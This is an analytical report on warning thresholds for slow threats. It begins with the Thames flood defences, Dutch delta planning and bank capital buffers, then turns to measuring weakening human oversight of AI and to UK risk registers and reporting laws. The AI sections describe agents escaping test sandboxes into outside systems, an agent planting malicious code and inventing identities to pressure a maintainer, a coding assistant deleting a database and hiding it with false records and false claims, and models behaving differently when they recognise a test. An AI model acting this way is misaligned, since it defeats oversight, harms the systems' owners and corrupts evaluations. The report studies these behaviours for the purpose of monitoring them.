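Under the plan, when projections change, the agency changes the dates by which owners must raise the defences, but not the required heights. This makes a threshold harder to argue away, because each review decides only how soon the work must be finished.

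### A decision that may already be late

The 2040 date for choosing a barrier was in doubt just over three years after the agency announced it. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

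With a lead time of 30 years, the government would have to decide between 2020 and 2030. Even if the work took only 20 years, it would have to decide between 2030 and 2040, so the existing deadline would be just in time in the best case. The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

The same report projected 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency plans to stop using the barrier against river floods by 2035, which gives it some leeway. But if the projection already allows for that change, the walls are also due much sooner than 2050.

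The plan is weaker on who must act. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences by number, or 39% by length. An 1879 law lets it repair neglected defences in London and charge the owners, but outside London it has no express power to make owners do the work.

Funding is a bigger problem. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, including replacing the barrier, and warns that government grants will not cover it. The more recent figure for the barrier alone is higher, though the two estimates may use different prices. In UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's advisers asked the environment secretary for long-term funding and for the plan to have legal status in local planning.

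The plan still goes further than the flood foresight project of 2004, which set no deadline for action. It is also a rare documented case where monitoring and modelling changed an official deadline for dealing with a slow threat. The first big test of whether the deadlines lead to higher walls comes in 2040.

### The Dutch signal group

The Netherlands relies more on expert judgement. Its Delta Programme plans for flooding, water shortages and climate change, and reviews its main strategies every six years. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL (2016), evaluated the programme and recommended a group to regularly analyse changes outside it. The Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme for the government, set one up. Its members come from bodies such as the meteorological institute and the national statistics office, and it normally advises the commissioner every autumn. In principle,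 the programme can change its strategies "every year if necessary, every six years if possible".

The group has mainly warned that sea-level rise might accelerate after 2050. This warning led to a national research programme on sea-level rise, whose results were to inform the six-yearly review in 2026. Haasnoot and two colleagues noted in 2018 that such signals had prompted research but had not yet changed or speeded up the plan. Two of the three were close to the work they described, as van Alphen worked for the commissioner and Haasnoot for Deltares, a research institute represented in the group. Starting with research was reasonable, since it is cheap compared with rebuilding a coastline and the acceleration was still uncertain.

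The link between indicators and advice was loose. *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022) found that the programme had named eight indicators in 2018 but that the group had not monitored them systematically. The group told the evaluators that it had no direct connection to the six-yearly review. Six of the 15 interviewees seriously doubted that the group added much, although all of them thought somebody should be watching for signals. One complained that the word "signal" suggested nobody was obliged to act.

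The evaluators recommended a broader remit, more support and a closer focus on the six-yearly review. The Deltacommissaris (2024) then asked Petersen, by then the group's chair, to work out the details. The group has since added members from the public health institute and the social research office, according to the Delta Programme. It can now notice more kinds of change, but nobody is required to act on what it finds.

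### Bank capital and the credit-to-GDP gap

Banking has a more exact rule. When households and firms borrow much faster than the economy grows, the losses may not appear for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up this extra capital in good times and can use it to absorb losses in a downturn.

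The committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. This is the ratio of private-sector credit to annual GDP, minus the ratio's long-run trend. Below a gap of 2 percentage points the guide gives a buffer of zero, and above 10 points it gives 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

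$$\text{buffer} = 2.5\% \times \frac{\text{gap} - 2}{10 - 2}$$

If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need £2.5 billion of extra capital. Authorities normally give banks up to a year to raise it, so the signal has to arrive well before the crisis.

In *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2011), Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis compared the credit-to-GDP gap with other indicators and found it the best guide to when banks should build up capital. The gap was less useful for deciding when to release the capital, because it falls too slowly once a crisis begins. The Bank for International Settlements, where all three worked, later used a gap of 10 percentage points as a warning level. It chose its warning levels to predict at least two-thirds of past crises up to three years ahead,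 with as few false alarms as possible. A level fitted to past crises will usually predict those crises better than later ones. In early 2016 China's gap was about 30 points, but no systemic banking crisis followed in the next three years.

The gap is also hard to measure at the time. Edge and Meisenzahl showed in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011) that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because the estimated trend changes as more years of data arrive. If a reading of 6 could later become 0 or 12, the correct buffer could have been anything from zero to the full 2.5%.

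The Basel Committee therefore told authorities to use judgement rather than follow the guide mechanically, and they have departed from it in both directions. The Bank of England raised the British buffer to 1% in November 2017, when the guide gave zero. It argued that the borrowing boom before 2008 had pushed up the trend and made current borrowing look low. Canada kept its buffer at zero in early 2017 despite a gap above 10 points, though it had tightened its mortgage rules. In 2022 the Basel Committee endorsed keeping some buffer in place even when risks are neither high nor low, a practice that had already spread among regulators.

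The guide is still useful despite these departures. EU law requires authorities to publish its figure every quarter and to justify the buffer they set, so a regulator can overrule the figure but has to do so publicly. In Groningen, nobody had to publicly justify their response when the experts raised their estimate of the largest possible earthquake.

### How thresholds fail

The credit gap can miss a creeping crisis. Suppose credit rises from 100% of GDP to 160% over 30 years, by two points every year. The trend rises at the same pace, so the gap stays close to zero and the guide never indicates a need for a buffer, even though the country has far more debt. Any indicator that compares a threat with its recent past will miss a steady deterioration. A fixed reference point, such as the height of a wall, avoids this problem.

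An indicator can also respond to the wrong thing. Repullo and Saurina pointed out in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011) that the credit-to-GDP ratio rises when GDP falls, so following the guide can mean raising capital requirements in a recession, when banks most need to keep lending. The number of barrier closures has a similar flaw, since it includes closures for river floods as well as high tides.

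People may also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. If regulators counted only bank loans, lenders could move business to firms outside the banking system and the measured risk would fall. The Basel Committee chose a broad definition of credit partly to prevent this. The barrier's operators could keep closures under 50 by letting more high tides through, which would increase the risk of flooding upstream.

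Authorities can weaken the threshold itself, as the British government did when it replaced its targets for resistant infections. Sometimes a change has good reasons, as with the trend in British credit. If authorities published the result under both the old and the new rule, outsiders could judge whether the change was justified.

Some threats have no agreed measure. The Dutch group has reported on public attitudes to climate change and on people's perception of risk, but it is hard to say what level of either should oblige a minister to act. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that critical values are hard to define for qualitative signs and for developments not yet well understood. The warning levels proposed for AI have the same problem. In such cases a government can still set a review date and name the person who must make a decision then.

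## Indicators of weakening human oversight over AI

Unlike sea level, the quality of human oversight of AI has no agreed measure. This is partly because oversight can weaken in two separate ways. AI systems may escape the constraints their operators set, for example by entering computers they have no permission to use. People and institutions may also hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer check them, even if every system follows its instructions.

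### Two processes

The first process causes incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found an AI agent inside its systems. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human input. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production database. They took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

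*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the second process, which rarely makes the news. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Each step may be sensible, as when a company lets AI approve routine refunds because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Competition then makes the steps hard to reverse, since a company that keeps slow human checks may lose business to one that drops them. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) also blames competition for pushing AI into use faster than people can control it.

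Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with more than oversight, because people could lose influence over an institution they can still inspect. But losing the ability to check decisions is an important part of what they describe, and is easier to measure than a loss of influence.

Escapes by AI systems are precursor events that can draw attention to a creeping crisis. Handing decisions over to AI causes few such events, so a government that counted only incidents could miss this shift entirely. The shift can also hide escapes, because fewer people are left who would notice one.

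### What could be measured

A government or company could start with indicators like these:

| Process | Indicator | Sign of weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems escaping constraints | Unauthorised actions per million tasks | Rises |
| | Time from an unauthorised action to its discovery | Lengthens |
| | Share of such actions that the operator finds before an outsider does | Falls |
| | Share of practice shutdowns that work | Falls |
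| People handing over decisions | Share of important AI decisions that a person reviews, and the time spent on each | Either falls |
| | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Falls |
| | Time needed to correct an error after someone finds it | Lengthens |
| | Speed and quality of work in drills without AI | Either falls |

The share of work that people review is the most obvious indicator, but it can stay at 100% while oversight weakens. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours a day to check 1,000 AI-written code changes, 20 of which are faulty. They spend six minutes on each and catch 80% of the faults, so four get through. A year later the AI writes 5,000 changes a day, 100 of them faulty, and the same reviewers still check every change but have only 72 seconds for each. If they now catch 40% of the faults, 60 get through every day, 15 times as many as before. Planting a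 known number of errors and counting how many the reviewers find would reveal the problem.

The incidents of 2026 show why time to discovery matters. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the AI company Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three months. The agents at Hugging Face took an action every 22 seconds on average, so someone who checked the agents' logs once a day could have been about 3,900 actions behind.

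Drills without AI would show whether people can still do the work themselves. Some evidence from medicine suggests they may lose this ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the aid, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, but it shows that an organisation can measure such a loss.

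### Seven indicators and six levels

The most developed warning system for loss of control comes from Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which the Institute for Security and Technology published in February. They adapted a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list what they would expect to see before an attack, and then watch for evidence of it. The list for AI draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two crisis simulations. It has seven indicators:

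- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the operator's while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge;
- deception, or causing people to believe something false;
- self-preservation, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to networks or extra permissions;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an objective that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation;
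- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour after deployment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. They then define six levels of warning.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
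| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale |

In February the authors took no formal position on the current level, but in an interview that month Tkeshelashvili said that a gradual erosion of human oversight was "already happening" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Q&A*, 2026). In August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2.

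The framework mostly covers the first process, because all seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do distinguish loss of control *of* AI, in which a system bypasses its safeguards, from loss of control *to* AI, in which people gradually surrender decisions, which they compare to Soviet citizens ceding property and free speech to the party. But if a ministry let AI decide every benefit claim and dismissed the staff who could check the decisions, the seven indicators would not necessarily change.

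### Whether two assessors would choose the same level

A warning scale is useful only if different people, given the same evidence, would choose roughly the same level. We can test this with the August assessment, whose most serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the attempt and rejected the code.

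| Criterion | Level | Does the case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only in controlled tests | 1 | Arguably, since it began as a test |
| Isolated incident in real use | 2 | Yes, if acting on a real project counts |
| Two or more indicators in the same system | 3 | Yes |
| Three or more indicators in a single case | 4 | Yes: resource acquisition, deception and manipulation |
| Measurable harm | 4 | No evidence of any |
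| Corrections do not work | 5 | No, the maintainer stopped it |

A careful assessor could therefore defend any level from 1 to 4, largely because the scale does not specify whether a case must meet every criterion listed for Level 4 or only one.

The same problem arises with a 2025 incident described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. A coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, created false records that hid the deletion, and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. They link the case to deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at Level 2, but it involved these three indicators as well as concealment and harm, all of which appear under Level 4.

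Counting indicators is unreliable because they overlap. A false statement that hides a mistake is deception, but it may also count as self-preservation, which includes concealing errors, and as scheming if it helps the system evade oversight. This overlap can raise a case from Level 2 to Level 4 on the basis of one act, without the act being any more dangerous.

The criteria also changed between February and August. The original scale requires either isolated incidents in real use *or* several research findings on the same indicator for Level 2. In August the Institute for Security and Technology said Level 2 requires both a move into real use *and* several signs of the same indicator. It also found that the summer's incidents involved two companies and shared the same indicator and three enabling conditions, which sounds much like the "consistent patterns" of Level 3.

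In the February interview, Verma distinguished Level 3 from Level 4 more simply, by whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the malicious code belongs below Level 4 because the maintainer could refuse it. Level 2 is a reasonable choice for the summer as a whole, but an outsider could not have derived it from the published criteria alone.

The scale also has no time limit. Researchers have already found signs in experiments and in real use, so strictly the world can never return to Level 0 or Level 1. Counting only signs from the previous 12 months would solve this. The scale could also define "widespread" with a number and specify whether the level applies to an incident, a company or the whole world. Several assessors could then rate the same 20 cases and publish how often they agreed.

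A rival scale, from the safety organisation Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), focuses on consequences. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control: deviation, bounded and strict. Cases are placed on two axes, one for how many people they affect and how badly, and the other for how hard the harm is to interrupt. Assessors may find it easier to agree on these than on whether a system was scheming. But a scale that depends on harm gives less warning of a slow threat, so a government would probably want both scales.

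### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to count incidents directly. It built a prototype Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, that searches public posts on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method and reports results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

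The researchers first searched for posts that mentioned AI together with a sign of misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how strongly they showed scheming or related behaviour, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more, then merged reports of the same event.

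| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but many are only posts that the first filter could not rule out. Fewer than one in 200 led to a credible report.

The model gave 516 of the 698 incidents the minimum qualifying score of 5, so a threshold of 6 would have reduced the count to 182. Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. That is a good result for a small test, and the warning levels have been checked less. Still, the count depends heavily on how strictly one model scores, and that model, Claude, is also the system involved in some of the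 incidents.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, such as lost files that users could restore from backups. More serious cases included permanently deleted data and a 13-hour outage in part of Amazon's cloud service. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident, and they acknowledge that simple incompetence could explain many of the worst cases. Whether a system misunderstood its instructions or defied them matters less for oversight than for research on scheming, because either way it did something its user had not authorised.

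Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. A general increase in complaints therefore does not explain all of the growth in incidents.

AI loss of control incidents reached a record high in July 2026, according to news reports in August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on the centre's figures, gives 306 for July and 158 for June.

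July's doubling mostly reversed an earlier fall. Incidents rose from 5.3 a day in June to 9.9 a day in July (306 in total), about the same as the 10.0 a day in March, the last month of the original study. The record seems to refer to the 30 days up to 7 August, for which DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) gives an average of 11.3 a day. That is 13% above the March level, if the method stayed the same. Anyone who saw only the fivefold rise to March, or only the doubling in July, would have expected much faster growth.

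### Why a count needs a denominator

The number of incidents that people report is the product of three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{tasks} \times \text{incidents per task} \times \text{share reported}$$

The Observatory counts only the result. The following invented figures show four ways to get from 65 incidents a month to 319.

| | Tasks | Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Share reported | Reported incidents |
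|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 million | 1 | 6.5% | 65 |
| Behaviour gets worse | 10 million | 4.9 | 6.5% | 319 |
| Use grows | 49 million | 1 | 6.5% | 319 |
| Reporting grows | 10 million | 1 | 31.9% | 319 |
| Use grows and behaviour improves | 98 million | 0.5 | 6.5% | 319 |

In the last row, AI systems have become twice as reliable, yet the published count is the same as if they had become almost five times worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack the denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved but did not. Their comparison with other posts partly controls for changes in what people discuss online, but not for growth in the use of agents, and companies released several new agents during those five months. The rise was statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not help to choose between the rows.

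The total number of incidents still matters. If use grows fivefold and behaviour stays the same, people will have five times as many incidents to find and repair. A regulator needs the total to decide how many investigators to hire and the rate to decide whether a new model is safer than the last.

A fall in the number of recorded incidents can also be a sign of weakening oversight. For example, if people check their AI agents' work half as often, they might notice only half as many incidents even though just as many occur.

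The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the July figure, since many never reach social media. A briefing page from the Royal Australian Air Force draws this conclusion, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues agree. However, underreporting only affects the trend if it changes over time.

Databases built from news stories can also miss incidents, since journalists rarely cover events such as a deleted folder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that one of these databases, the AI Incident Database, contained only a small fraction of the incidents in their own dataset. News-based monitors can also count the same events more than once. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, but it describes news coverage of the Observatory's July count of some 300 existing incidents.

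### What companies could add

AI companies are in the best position to supply the denominator because they can count how often people use their systems. Anthropic's review, for example, covered 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, across the three incidents, a model reached systems outside the test. The company could compare that rate, about four in every 100,000 runs, with next year's.

Even then, the rate depends on which runs are counted. The models could reach outside systems only because a set-up mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet. If only 600 of the runs had such a connection, the rate would be 1% rather than 0.004%. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute attributed 15 of 17 unauthorised actions in its tests to Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts do not show that Claude was more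 likely to misbehave.

One of the few company figures on the second process comes from Google DeepMind. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google DeepMind gave this as evidence of how far AI had automated its research. The figure is less useful as a measure of oversight, because a person can steer a change without checking the result carefully, and someone may have reviewed the other 12% after the AI finished.

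If the figure fell to 60% next year, the AI might need less help, or the company might have stopped checking. To tell these apart, the company would have to publish how many changes a person reviewed before they took effect, how long the reviews took and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. A single number from one company also cannot show a trend, so the definition would have to stay the same from year to year.

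### When systems behave differently under observation

An AI system's behaviour, unlike sea level, may depend on whether anybody is measuring it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research from September 2025, in which models often showed in their written reasoning that they recognised a test. The models acted covertly less often when they did so.

This can make a threat appear to shrink. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 0.5% of the tests it recognises and in 5% of other tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

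$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$$

If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.6%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had more than halved, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

A model can also take a harmful action because it mistakes a real setting for a test. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found models that mistook ordinary conversations for tests, so this kind of error can also happen outside laboratories.

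In February, before the summer's incidents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

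Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of the problem. The Observatory's greatest strength is probably that its incidents come from such use rather than from tests, but users can report only what they notice. Companies can also check a random sample of their systems' past work. They should look at what a system did as well as its written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading.

An organisation can test human oversight by planting errors in the AI output its staff review. Reviewers will probably read more closely if they know that a batch contains planted errors, so the organisation should plant a few throughout the year without announcing when. Developers could publish, next to each result, the share of tests that a model appeared to recognise as tests. If misbehaviour falls while that share rises, the improvement may not be real.

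## Whether foresight bodies could track AI oversight

Someone would have to collect these indicators, compare them over time and report the results to a person who can act on them. Britain's risk and foresight bodies already publish a lot about AI, but little of it covers whether people can still check, correct or stop AI systems.

### AI in the British registers

The AI entry in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased outputs, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. A diagram links AI to seven other risks, including organised crime and biological attacks. The government warns in the opening definition that AI may outpace safety measures, but it does not discuss systems that escape human control in the rest of the entry. It comes closest to the subject of people handing over decisions to AI when it mentions that deskilling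 could make some jobs easier to get.

This omission also affects the National Risk Register, because the UK government requires departments to link the register's acute risks to the chronic ones. A department that does so will consider criminals using AI for cyber attacks, because the entry covers them, but nothing prompts it to consider an AI agent that breaks into a system without any criminal's help.

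The 2026 guide to the register also treats AI as a chronic risk and as a tool for attackers, and none of the additions that July concerns loss of control. The new entry on digital resilience failure may cover some of the consequences of losing control, since a hospital whose computers stop working needs much the same help whatever the cause. But planning for those consequences would not show whether the danger was growing.

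In February 2026 the Cabinet Office answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), did not promise that it would, but said the science and technology department's own AI risk register already included them. The answer gave no score, indicator or review date, so outsiders cannot tell how serious officials think these scenarios are.

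Another question concerned how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by describing research by the UK AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The research and the fund may both be valuable, but they do not coordinate preparations across departments.

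The government went further in October, after the summer's incidents. The AI minister told Parliament that officials were "taking the first steps" towards a plan for dealing with serious harm by AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that essential services need better protection from. Neither announcement mentions the AI risk register, or the department that kept it in February.

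### Five futures and a question for departments

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers human oversight more fully. The office worked on the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science department, and published them on 15 June. They replace a set it developed in 2023 and published in April 2025.

For the original set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 the office rewrote the scenarios and their evidence, and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. It now scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

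| Future | Capability | Security | Human oversight in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | AI has limited autonomy, and workers check on it periodically |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Workers still check, but some rogue systems evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | People remain involved in most tasks, though their own skills decline |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | People approve major decisions but override AI less and less |
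| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | People approve what they barely understand, and the leading system hides its aims |

The Transformation Economy scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security even though people in it are losing influence over decisions. The score reflects whether AI systems behave as intended and how much harm criminals do with them. The office discusses the loss of influence under job losses. A department that tracked only the security score would conclude that this future was going well.

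The Take-Off scenario closely resembles a creeping crisis. Incidents seem isolated, each fix appears to work, and competition leads people to dismiss the warnings.

The office does not say how likely each future is, and it assumes that the British government does not intervene, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. To work out how they would know which future was approaching, it suggests that departments ask, "What would we need to measure and monitor to know this?" They choose the measures themselves, and do not have to answer the question or send their answers to anyone. A department could track how often its staff override AI, for example, but that figure would also fall if the AI made fewer mistakes.

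The European Commission came closer to naming the problem in its 2025 foresight report, which recommended assessing the risk of misalignment in the most advanced models. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is one way people can lose control of it. But the Commission did not propose a metric to track from one report to the next.

### How much can change between two editions

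The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) appeared on 14 July, 18 months after the previous edition. A quantity that doubles every six months grows eightfold in that time. This matters most if a response takes a long time to prepare, because a trigger has to allow for both the response and the wait until somebody next looks at the figures:

$$\text{trigger} = \text{limit} \times 2^{-(L+R)/d}$$

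*L* is the time the response takes, *R* is the longest gap between two readings, and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose a government wants to keep unauthorised actions by AI agents below 100 per million tasks, the rate doubles every six months, and new safeguards take a year to introduce. The table shows what would happen if officials checked the rate only when each document was published.

| Reading | Gap | Growth between readings | Trigger per million tasks |
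|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly figures | 3 months | 1.4 times | 18 |
| *AI Scenarios* (April 2025 to June 2026) | 14 months | 5 times | 5 |
| National Risk Register (January 2025 to July 2026) | 18 months | 8 times | 3 |
| EU foresight reports (July 2023 to September 2025) | 26 months | 20 times | 1.2 |
| *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025 to July 2029 at the latest) | 48 months | 256 times | 0.1 |

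With quarterly figures, officials could wait until the rate reached 18, but with four years between figures they would have to act at one unauthorised action in ten million tasks. That rate is so low that a few chance events could set off the trigger.

Some measures of AI capability have grown faster than this. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. These rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that pace, task length would grow nearly sixtyfold between two registers. The office cautions that the figures cover structured tasks and do not show how independently AI works elsewhere.

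Human oversight need not weaken as fast as AI improves. Nobody has shown that the rate of unauthorised actions doubles every six months, and the Loss of Control Observatory recorded about as many incidents a day in July 2026 as in March. Organisations also take time to change how they work, so a yearly survey might be enough to show whether they are handing decisions over to AI. Officials can also check figures more often than they publish them, as they already do with the classified risk assessment. The gaps in the table are therefore a bigger problem for outsiders, who see only the published editions.

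### What companies have to report

Measuring AI oversight more often helps only if the government gets the data, and few laws require companies to supply it. The main laws cover serious incidents involving the most advanced models.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office |
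| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office; for imminent danger, an appropriate public authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

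In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Companies must also report a model that, outside of testing, deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These definitions are reasonable for an emergency office, but precursor events are usually smaller, so a government that wants to detect a slow threat early also needs to know about minor incidents.

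Britain is considering a wider reporting duty. Narayan told Parliament that the government might use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and drinking water, to have near misses identified and reported. Other laws leave out such precursor events. It is not yet clear whether the duty would fall on AI developers or only on the hospitals and utilities that use their systems, and a hospital could report only the near misses it had noticed.

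None of these duties covers the gradual handover of decisions to AI. A company that halves the time its staff spend checking AI output has no incident to report. The government could start with its own departments, which would need no new law. In two recent pilots, AI helped find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. The government could, for example, publish how thoroughly people checked those fixes.

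### The breach of the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what can happen when nobody is required to tell the affected government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

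The government learned of the breach only in September, at least two months later. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI may not have been the only cause of delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

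The foreign laws would probably not have helped much. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach would not have counted as loss of control under California law. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but the report goes to an office in Brussels that has no general duty to pass it on to Australia. The five days also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline would not prevent slow discovery, such as the three months Anthropic took to notice its earliest incident.

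A better rule for cases like this would require the developer to tell the affected system's owner directly, wherever the owner is. The owner could then close the gap at once, and the national authorities could add the case to their count.

### Who could act on a warning

An official who receives a prompt report may still lack the power to act on it. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the Observatory, found that the UK government lacked emergency powers it would need in a serious AI incident. The same year RAND, an American research organisation, proposed that governments prepare for loss of control much as they do for other emergencies, with arrangements for detecting, escalating and containing incidents.

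Such arrangements matter because there may be little time to improvise. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active for only four and a half days, and an incident that short could easily end before a minister had established which law applied.

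The UK's system of lead departments works best when a risk clearly belongs to one of them, as flooding does. But if an AI agent spread from a company's servers into a hospital's computers, the health department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI minister would each have a claim to lead. The Cabinet Office has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for crises. That review would be a sensible place to decide who should lead in such cases.

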